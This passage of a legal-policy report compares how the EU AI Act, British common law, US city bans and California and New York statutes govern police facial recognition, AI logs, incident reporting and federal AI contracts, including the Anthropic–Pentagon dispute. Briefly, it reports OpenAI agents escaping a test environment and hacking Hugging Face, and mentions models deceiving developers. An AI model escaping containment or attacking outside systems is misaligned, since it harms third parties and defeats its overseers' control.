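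EDRi also has to show that fining marchers is "law enforcement", which the Act ties to criminal offences. If an infraction isn't a criminal offence, the ban might not cover live scanning for infractions, and people would be less protected from police pursuing jaywalkers than from police pursuing murderers. EDRi answers that EU judges consider an offence's nature and penalty as well as its national label. In 2021, for example, the EU's Court of Justice treated Latvian traffic offences as criminal although Latvian law called them administrative. The claim that Hungarian data law treats infractions as criminal procedures is less convincing, because the definition EDRi quotes lists infractions and criminal offences separately.

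If the ban applies, no exception fits. Organising a banned assembly was a crime, but its maximum sentence was one year, below the four-year threshold, and attending one carried only a fine.

The Hungarian law is better read as not authorising live facial recognition, because it lacks the required approvals and limits. Any identification during a march would therefore be illegal. If the police ran photographs from the march through the system the next day, the ban in Article 5 would not apply, and Article 26(10) does not yet apply. EDRi's claim that the statute itself breaches the Act because it does not rule out live use is the weakest part of its case. Article 5 forbids a use of AI, and a statute that never mentions timing can also be used lawfully.

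Older human rights and data protection law would still apply. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated a peaceful protester's right to privacy by using facial recognition to pursue a minor offence. *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights* (Simon, Iwańska and colleagues) notes that the EU's rights charter must be read consistently with the European Convention on Human Rights. It also cites the strict-necessity test in the Law Enforcement Directive. These arguments don't depend on how long the police wait before searching, so for recorded images they are stronger than the argument based on the AI Act.

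#### What the Commission and the courts did

The Commission did not take a position at first. A spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that legality under the AI Act would depend on whether police used the software live or afterwards. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, thought scanning the march would also clearly breach the EU's general data protection law. According to De Groot's briefing, the Commission condemned the Hungarian law as a violation of the AI Act, a stronger position than the spokesperson's. János Bóka, Hungary's EU affairs minister at the time, denied that there was a Pride ban (Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*).

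Hungary's supreme court, the Curia, ruled on the ban on the event, not on facial recognition. It overturned two police decisions for lack of proof that the new events continued earlier Pride marches, then upheld a ban on 20 June 2025. It declined to refer the matter to the EU's Court of Justice, reasoning in one decision that the dispute was purely internal and unrelated to EU law. That reasoning would be hard to repeat in a case about facial recognition, which the AI Act and the Law Enforcement Directive both regulate.

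The city of Budapest held the march anyway, and an estimated 200,000 to 300,000 people came. *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*, by ECNL, a group that supports civil society organisations, reports that observers saw facial recognition vans at the 2025 Prides in Budapest and Pécs. The presence of the vans does not establish whether police compared anyone's face on the spot. In September 2025, ECNL and two other groups asked the European Commission to open infringement proceedings (ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act in Hungary* (2025)). ECNL's later account describes the use of facial recognition in Hungary as still unchallenged.

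On 21 April 2026 the Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 law stigmatises LGBTI+ people and breaches EU law, including the EU's founding values (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Values of the European Union*, 2026). In June prosecutors dropped charges against a mayor and an activist who had helped to organise the 2025 events (Human Rights Watch, *Hungarian Prosecutors Drop Pride-Related Charges*, 2026). TASZ (2026), the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, wrote that the ruling had left the assembly ban without substance, although the ban remained on the statute book. A new government took office in May, and on 13 October parliament approved a bill to remove the anti-LGBTQ provisions from the 2021 law (Lavers, *Hungarian lawmakers approve bill to remove anti-LGBTQ provisions from ‘child protection’ law*, 2026).

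The facial recognition amendment covers every infraction, so it can stay in force after the ban that prompted it ends. It was still in force in June 2026, when six organisations asked the government to restore the earlier limits and hold a public consultation on which offences justify the technology (HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026)). The episode is poor evidence that the AI Act restrains police, because an older set of EU rights and an election removed the threat to marchers.

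### Britain's common-law powers

Britain is outside the EU, and the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) points out that facial recognition spread through British police forces without specific legislation. Police rely on their general common law powers to keep the peace and to prevent and detect crime.

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged this after South Wales Police used live facial recognition near him in Cardiff, on a shopping street in 2017 and at a protest against an arms fair in 2018. The High Court dismissed the claim in 2019 and held that the common-law powers were sufficient. Bridges did not appeal that point. The Court of Appeal still found the use unlawful in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), because three things were missing:

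- *Limits on discretion.* The force's policies left too much to individual officers, who could decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The interference with privacy was therefore not "in accordance with the law".
- *A proper data protection assessment.* The force had wrongly assumed that it was not infringing the right to privacy, so it had not assessed the risks correctly.
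- *A check for bias.* The force had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software performed worse for some races or for women, as its equality duty required.

Bridges lost on proportionality because the court thought the potential benefits were great and the effect on any one passer-by small. The court also accepted that a force's own published policies could form part of the legal framework, so the police could repair the defects it had found without a statute. After *Bridges*, these policies became one of the main limits on the cameras, despite their low legal rank. A force can tighten or loosen them itself, but a court may still decide that they leave officers too much discretion.

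South Wales Police had used the system about 50 times by April 2019 and may have scanned around 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018. The Metropolitan Police in London has since scanned far more. Its annual report for the year to September 2025 lists 203 deployments, more than 3.1 million faces and 962 arrests, or roughly one arrest for every 3,300 faces. There were ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people, which is a low total for a system on that scale but too few to measure bias. Tests by the National Physical Laboratory found a larger problem in the software that police used to search recorded images, which *Bridges* had not covered. At one setting, it returned false matches in 5.5 per cent of searches for Black people and 0.04 per cent for white people.

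In December 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, began consulting on new rules for police use of facial recognition and similar tools. The consultation closed on 12 February 2026, and the ministry promised a response within twelve weeks. The accompanying *Options assessment* committed the government to "a series of legislative measures". It also listed wider and faster adoption of AI among its aims, so the new law may confirm police powers as much as limit them. Until Parliament passes that law, the common law and the *Bridges* conditions still apply.

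The consultation responses disagree about whether Britain should follow the EU AI Act. Liberty, a civil liberties group, recommended a model inspired by the Act. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* warned against copying it, calling its safeguards "at best vague and at worst circumventable". In *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, Webster (2026), the UK's biometrics commissioner, asked for a regulator that could turn principles such as necessity and proportionality into working rules. Liberty is right about live facial recognition, because a senior officer approves deployments in Britain, while the Act would require approval from a judge or independent authority. Statewatch's criticism applies better to the Act's rules on recorded footage.

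### San Francisco's ban

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first major American city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition. The ordinance also forbids them to obtain or use information from it. A ban only on owning the software would let police send photographs to another agency to be searched.

Police authority to investigate crime comes mainly from state law, and the ordinance leaves it intact but removes one tool. Its exceptions follow the limits of the city's power:

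- *Federal sites.* The ban does not cover federally regulated facilities at the airport and the port.
- *Elected law enforcement officials.* The district attorney and the sheriff can escape the ordinance by certifying in writing that it would obstruct their investigative or prosecutorial work.
- *Unrequested information.* A department does not breach the ban by receiving a match that it did not ask for, provided it records this in its annual report.

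The last exception is hard to avoid. The city cannot stop federal agents from running a search, and its officers cannot be expected to forget a name they have been told. But it is also the easiest to abuse, because police often work with federal and state agencies that face no such ban. In 2020 the San Francisco Chronicle reported on a gun case in which officers had circulated a suspect's photograph to other agencies. A regional intelligence centre, where local, state and federal agencies share information, ran it through facial recognition and returned a name. The police maintained that they had not requested the search. Under the ordinance, the same match would have been illegal if an officer had asked for it.

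The Washington Post found in May 2024 that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies to run at least five facial recognition searches since the city's ban, none of which produced a match. The department admitted that the requests broke the ordinance, and the city imposed no penalty. So few requests in five years suggest that most officers complied, but the count includes only requests that left a written record.

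A 2022 New Orleans ordinance let police request searches of still images to find specific suspects in violent crimes, and required reports to the city council. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that officers had instead received live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras since early 2023. The alerts contributed to at least 34 arrests, most of which never appeared in the reports to the council. The police chief suspended the alerts in April 2025, after the newspaper began asking questions.

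The EU ban is better drafted on this point because it defines law enforcement to include activities carried out on behalf of the police, so it would cover a private camera network that sent live alerts to officers. Neither American ordinance could apply to a federal agency that ran the same search for its own purposes.

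## How do records and secrecy laws affect AI safety duties?

A regulator or court can check compliance with an AI safety duty only if someone has kept a record of what the system did and lets an outsider see it. Older laws on privacy, evidence and public records affect both record-keeping and access, but they cause fewer outright conflicts than one might expect. Some of the strictest secrecy comes from new AI statutes that exempt safety reports from public records laws.

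### How long must logs last?

Under the EU AI Act, providers and deployers of high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs they control for as long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. These duties start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing. Data protection law, by contrast, lets organisations keep personal data only as long as they need it.

The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless EU or national law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. The effect of this exception depends on who holds the logs. An employer that uses AI to rank job applicants, for example, must follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which sets no fixed retention period. It allows processing that EU law requires, and applicants cannot make the employer erase data it has a legal duty to keep. The employer can therefore obey both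 laws by keeping the logs for six months, but needs another reason, such as a pending complaint, to keep them much longer.

National police laws, by contrast, often contain specific time limits, because the Law Enforcement Directive requires member states to set limits for erasing police data or for reviewing whether police still need it. The AI Act would normally outrank those laws, but the clause gives the national laws priority. If the police force in the running example were in the EU, the thirty-day limit in its surveillance records act could shorten the log period to thirty days, even though the legislature had never considered face matching.

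Splitting the log into personal and technical data would help less than under the invented AI rule. For face-matching systems, Article 12 of the AI Act requires the log to include the input image whenever a search leads to a match, but the older act orders the force to destroy that image. The directive also requires police to log who consulted personal data and when. Those entries might show a wrongly accused person that an officer ran a search, but not which image the system matched.

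### The order to keep deleted chats

A court can override an organisation's deletion schedule to preserve evidence. *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI in a federal court in Manhattan, alleging that it copied their articles to train its models. They wanted to search ChatGPT's answers for passages from those articles, and argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were especially likely to delete their chats. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to delete and chats that privacy laws might require it to delete.

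OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days. The order covered ChatGPT's free version and its Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions, but not Enterprise or Edu. It also covered software developers' use of the models unless they had a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI objected that the order would force it to break its privacy commitments to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. One user tried to join the case and compared the order to mass surveillance. Wang refused the request, reasoning that telling a private company to keep evidence for a lawsuit does not amount to running a surveillance programme. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

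OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved the next month. It still had to keep what it had already saved, and the publishers could ask it to preserve logs from particular accounts. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

The order could also have put OpenAI in conflict with European law. Under the GDPR, a legal obligation justifies keeping data only if it comes from EU law or the law of an EU member state, so an American order does not qualify. The GDPR also lets companies refuse to erase data they need for legal claims, but this exception probably does not cover the chats of millions of people with no connection to the claim. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987) that a foreign law against handing over evidence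 does not stop an American court from ordering a party to produce it.

The privacy objection was strong because OpenAI had to keep an enormous number of private conversations so that the publishers could search for a few relevant ones. Safety logs carry the same risk, since litigants can ask for anything a company keeps for a regulator. The AI Act reduces this risk slightly by specifying what a face-matching log must contain, but it does not restrict the logs to safety uses.

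### Police reports drafted by AI

Some police officers use software that drafts incident reports from body camera audio. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, examined the best-known product, Axon's Draft One, in 2025 and found that it did not store the original draft. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate because stored drafts would create disclosure problems for police and prosecutors. Once an officer had edited the text and closed the program, nobody could tell which sentences the software had written.

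Older law allowed officials to destroy some notes and drafts. In *Killian v. United States* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that federal agents could destroy their notes in good faith after copying the contents into a final document. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), it held that police who fail to preserve potentially useful evidence violate the Constitution only if they act in bad faith. Prosecutors must give the defence any important evidence that favours the accused, but they cannot hand over a destroyed draft. California's public records law exempted preliminary drafts that an agency did not normally keep, if the public interest favoured withholding them.

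California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires police agencies to disclose the use of AI in official reports, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), a law firm's summary of new state laws. Agencies must also keep the first draft and an audit trail for as long as they keep the report. The trail must identify the officer and any footage the software used.

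SB 524 did not need a clause overriding older law to make police keep drafts. In the older rulings, courts declined to punish police for destroying drafts but gave them no right to do so, so an agency that keeps every draft obeys both old and new law. Once a draft is kept, the public records exemption for drafts that agencies do not keep probably no longer applies. Police can still refuse most requests under a separate exemption for investigative files, so defence lawyers are likely to benefit more than journalists.

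SB 524 may limit that benefit because one clause says that a draft written with AI is not an officer's statement. This is fair in cross-examination, because a lawyer should not confront officers with a sentence they never wrote. But California requires prosecutors to give the defence their witnesses' statements, and prosecutors could cite this clause to argue for leaving out the draft. They would still have a constitutional duty to disclose evidence that favours the defence. If the draft recorded that a suspect had cooperated and the officer deleted that sentence, the defence should receive the draft.

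SB 524 requires the audit trail to identify any recording used to create the report, but does not require the agency to keep that recording as long as the report. State guidelines recommend keeping footage that may be evidence for at least two years, and a report can be kept much longer. If the agency has deleted the footage by the time a lawyer reviews the report, the lawyer could see that an officer had changed the draft but not which version was accurate.

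### What California's frontier developers must disclose

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to "frontier developers". These are companies that train a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties fall only on large frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. As enacted in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the law requires a large developer to:

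- publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year
- publish a report with each new model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators were involved
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

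Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers. The Act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract or where federal law preempts it.

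### What the public cannot see

SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use risk summaries and employees' whistleblower reports from the California Public Records Act, the older law that lets anyone request government documents. That law already protected some trade secrets, and it let agencies withhold other records if the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighed the interest in disclosure. But an agency had to justify each refusal and release any part it could reasonably separate from the protected material. SB 53 replaces that weighing with an exemption for whole categories of documents, including parts whose release would harm nobody.

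California's constitution requires the legislature to justify any new limit on access to public records. In SB 53, the legislature did so in one sentence, saying that releasing the reports could endanger people or hamper officials dealing with an incident. That is a better reason to withhold some passages, and perhaps delay the release of others, than to withhold every report indefinitely.

Developers can also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with any federal or state law. The last ground is a yielding clause, so the duty to publish gives way to every other secrecy law. The provision is better drafted than Ontario's section 14 because the developer must describe and justify any redaction as far as its reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the full text for five years. But the developer first decides what counts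 as a trade secret, and the Act does not require it to send the state an unredacted copy.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, began with a stricter rule than California's SB 53. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 gave state officials access to a developer's safety protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, and signed the amendments in March 2026. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the amendments adopted California's coverage thresholds and much of its language. The amended law allows redactions on the same grounds as SB 53 (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026).

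The amendments weakened only some parts of the law. In December 2025, the New York law counted only harms involving at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It now uses California's lower figure for deaths and injuries. A large developer's framework must also describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each risk, whereas California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it.

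| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Public records requests | Reports exempt | Reports exempt, including after another agency receives them |
| State's yearly summary of incidents | From 2027 | From 2028, with recommended changes to the law |
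| Reports filed under an equivalent federal rule | No copy to the state required | Copy to the state required |
| Power to order more publication | None in the Act | State office may require it, including after an incident |
| Ownership | No disclosure required | Privately held large developers must name owners of 5 per cent or more |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

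New York's main advantage could become its regulator's power to make developers publish more. The regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, could require them to publish an account of each serious incident without waiting for the legislature. It cannot use that power to make the incident reports themselves public, because New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) exempts them from disclosure by statute. Large developers also need a current disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model in the state, according to New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). Registration opened before the law took effect, and the attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November 2026 (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

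### Does secrecy produce better reports?

Supporters of secrecy argue that companies will report more fully if competitors, journalists and plaintiffs cannot read the reports. An incident report may also describe a security hole that attackers could use before the developer fixes it.

Aviation offers the best evidence for the first argument. In December 1974 a TWA flight crashed into a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a reporting programme, and in 1976 it arranged for NASA, which does not punish pilots, to receive the reports. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA usually waives the penalty for an accidental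 violation that a pilot reports within ten days.

In 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers, protected them from punishment and exempted their reports from its freedom of information law. Reports to the country's air traffic service rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. Because all three rules changed at once, it is unclear how much of the increase was due to secrecy.

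SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, as aviation reporting systems do, but it doesn't protect the companies that file them from punishment. The Office of Emergency Services may send a report to other state agencies, and nothing in the Act stops the attorney general from using it against the company that filed it. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but a court could still order their disclosure in a lawsuit. A frontier developer therefore has less reason to be candid than a Danish air traffic controller did. NASA publishes a searchable database of aviation reports without names, and individual pilots are hard to identify among tens of thousands of reports a year. California's yearly summary must also be anonymous, but few companies train frontier models. Even a short description could reveal which one was involved, so the office may publish very little.

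Medical devices show the danger of withholding safety reports. For years the U.S. Food and Drug Administration let some manufacturers report known malfunctions in summaries that it left out of its public database. Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that the public database had received fewer than 100 reports about surgical staplers in 2016, while the hidden one had received nearly 10,000. Surgeons who checked the public figures would have thought the staplers far safer than they were. The agency ended the programme in 2019 and released the data.

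A regulator's failure to publish a risk assessment can also lead to deaths. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency let the planes keep flying with new instructions for pilots, and another crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. A congressional committee released the estimate that December. Earlier publication might not have grounded the planes sooner, but airlines and foreign regulators would have had the estimate when they decided whether to keep the planes in service.

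These cases support keeping reporters' names and unfixed security holes secret, but not keeping whole reports from everyone outside the regulator. California's rules keep more secret than the evidence justifies, especially the summaries of risks from internal use, which cover models that outsiders may never be able to test.

### Who checks the reports?

Secrecy would matter less if independent experts could see the documents. California's SB 53 originally required outside audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that duty before passing the bill (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). According to the same analysis, other late concessions to opponents made risk assessments for internal models confidential, removed whistleblower protection for contractors, and narrowed some categories of incident to those involving actual harm. Winshell's *California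 AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticises the narrower whistleblower eligibility, which covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety risks. California's general whistleblower law still protects others who report violations. New York's final law also dropped outside audits and has no whistleblower protection of its own (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

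Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 provides "disclosure of intentions" without verified compliance. That is slightly too harsh, because a large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own published framework. But the attorney general first has to find out about the breach, and SB 53 does not provide for inspections.

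The narrow definition of an incident soon proved a bigger problem than the records exemption. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the Act's incident categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

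California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for details of its model security (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He sued in November, alleging that the company had misled the public about how unsafe its products were (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). SB 53's savings clause preserves duties and remedies under other laws, so a company cannot defend itself in such a case by showing that it owed the state no incident report.

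*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, defends California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while the risks are still uncertain. It describes an arrangement in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims, an approach first outlined in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). But it accepts that California must strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The government's ability to check companies' claims is still weak, because an agency that receives only summaries has little to check them against.

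California has begun to fill that gap. Two laws signed in 2026 set up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models and a public register of AI auditors. On 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for wider incident reporting and compulsory independent testing throughout a model's training and use. Independent testers could examine trade secrets and security details without publishing them, much as NASA reads pilots' names and then removes them. The public would still need to see the testers' conclusions, so the legislature would have to keep them out of SB 53's exemption.

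## Can a government contract switch AI safety rules off?

A government contract cannot repeal a statute, but it can switch off a safety rule in two cases. The first is when the statute makes an exception for contracts, as California's SB 53 does for some federal ones. The second is when the rule exists only as a contract term that the buyer can remove. Many American safeguards exist only as contract terms because Congress has passed no general AI safety law.

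### How purchasing rules bind suppliers

A purchasing rule binds only companies that want to sell to the government, but that can be most of an industry. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for US government purchases, contains standard clauses that officials must include in certain types of contracts. Many of these clauses require the supplier to impose the same terms on its subcontractors, so they also bind companies that never deal with the government directly. Since *G.L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), courts have treated some mandatory clauses as part of a contract even when an official left them out.

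Agencies also set conditions that a company must meet before it can sell to them. A cloud service, for example, normally needs a security authorisation under a programme called FedRAMP. Agencies can exclude a company from government contracts for misconduct or because its products threaten the security of government systems.

Contract rules can require the same things as a safety law, such as testing and logs, but the buyer enforces them. An agency can waive a clause, drop it at renewal or overlook a breach, and people affected by the system usually can't sue. The city in the running example could require its supplier to build logging into the face-matching software. If the police later found the logs embarrassing, the city and the supplier could agree to remove the feature, unless the AI statute independently required it.

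### SB 53's federal-contract clause

Some federal contracts can override parts of SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Under section 5(d), the law does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal body.

The California Legislature did not define "strictly". The word presumably means that the developer cannot obey both the Act and the contract, which is close to the narrow view of conflict that Justices Deschamps and Fish took in *Lévis*. A contract that orders a developer to keep an incident secret would meet that test, but one that merely allows secrecy or makes reporting expensive would not. The words "to the extent" also limit the effect to the conflicting duty, so the developer would still have to meet its other duties.

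Suppose a federal agency hires a developer to adapt a frontier model and forbids the developer to tell anyone outside the federal government about the project. The model then escapes the developer's control and someone is injured. SB 53 requires the developer to report the incident to the state, but the contract prohibits the report, and the state never learns of the incident.

Section 5(d) applies to the whole Act, including the chapter on whistleblowers. That chapter bars a frontier developer from signing any contract that prevents its safety staff from reporting a catastrophic danger to the attorney general. If a federal contract contains such a term, the contract overrides the ban. Other laws still offer some protection, including California's general whistleblower law and federal statutes that protect many contractors' employees who report dangers to Congress or an inspector general.

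Nothing in section 5(d) requires the conflicting term to be necessary, or to predate the Act. A developer could propose a broad secrecy clause itself, and it would not have to tell the state that it was relying on the exemption. Federal courts are stricter when they excuse contractors from state law without any such clause. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), a Marine helicopter co-pilot drowned because the escape hatch opened outward, against the pressure of the water. The US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer escapes state liability for a design only under three conditions:

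- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment met them
- the manufacturer warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

California could have copied these conditions, or at least required the developer to notify the state.

The clause covers contracts between a federal entity and a frontier developer, so on a literal reading it does not cover a developer that supplies its model through another company. This limit may matter a lot, because the Defense Department has bought access to Anthropic's models through partner platforms.

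A contract term allowing "any lawful use" of a model probably doesn't trigger section 5(d) by itself, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and doesn't itself prohibit any use. A conflict could arise if a framework promises that every model will refuse to help design biological weapons, and a federal laboratory that studies defences orders a model that won't refuse. But a developer may amend its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A court could reasonably hold that a developer with this option faces no strict conflict.

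An exclusion in SB 53's definitions may exempt more than section 5(d) does. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government", a change that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists among those made to address opponents' concerns. A developer's framework therefore need not address the dangers of lawful military use, whatever the contract's terms. Developers must still report any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury, because the Act makes this a reportable incident without reference to catastrophic risk.

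### The federal rules on using and buying AI

On 3 April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued two memoranda to federal agencies. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it.

M-25-21 sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the staff who run it, make sure people can intervene, offer a way to appeal, and collect feedback from users. They had a year to comply, and must stop using systems that don't meet these requirements.

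An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system if the officer finds in writing that complying would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The second ground is broad, but the agency must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary, whereas Ontario's section 14 requires no such record.

M-25-22 applies these practices to contracts. Agencies must write terms that let them test and monitor high-impact systems, and must stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. A third memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, implements President Trump's order against "woke AI" and requires contracts for large language models to include principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. All three memoranda bind agencies, and their requirements bind a supplier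 only once an agency puts them into its contract.

M-25-21 and M-25-22 do not apply to national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding forces. Mistakes in these systems could kill people, yet they are covered only by the military's own policy and the supplier's contract, not by the federal government's most detailed safeguards.

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the government can use, published a draft AI clause. The clause would license the government to use a supplier's system for any lawful government purpose and prohibit the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies. It would also override conflicting commercial terms and require suppliers to use American AI systems.

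The ban on discretionary refusals could override SB 53, depending on whether a refusal counts as discretionary when the developer's safety framework requires it. The developer writes the framework, but SB 53 requires the developer to follow it. If that duty makes the refusal mandatory, the clause does not forbid it and SB 53 applies as usual. If the refusal is discretionary because the developer chose the rule, the clause forbids it and strictly conflicts with SB 53, which then gives way. The word "strictly" favours the reading that avoids a conflict, but a contracting officer does not have to agree. GSA could avoid the problem by exempting refusals that federal or state law requires.

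### The terms that Anthropic would not drop

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Department allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Department used the model.

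In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

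The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the Department, and gave the company three days to accept. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

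The formal exclusion followed in early March and relied on two older procurement laws. Congress did not write either law with an AI company's safety terms in mind. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | 2011 statute, after concerns about attacks on military networks | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
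| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Designation set aside, 27 August 2026 | Exclusion upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

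### Why the two courts disagreed

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had almost no evidence of a security threat. It relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later backed away from its claim that Anthropic had access to models already in use, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here".

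Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair hearing. She also held that the designation did not meet the 2011 law's definition of a supply chain risk. Even if it had, that law lets the Department exclude a company only from work on sensitive systems, not forbid contractors to deal with it at all. The legal summary *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that Justice Department lawyers had already conceded much of this in court, accepting that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Department.

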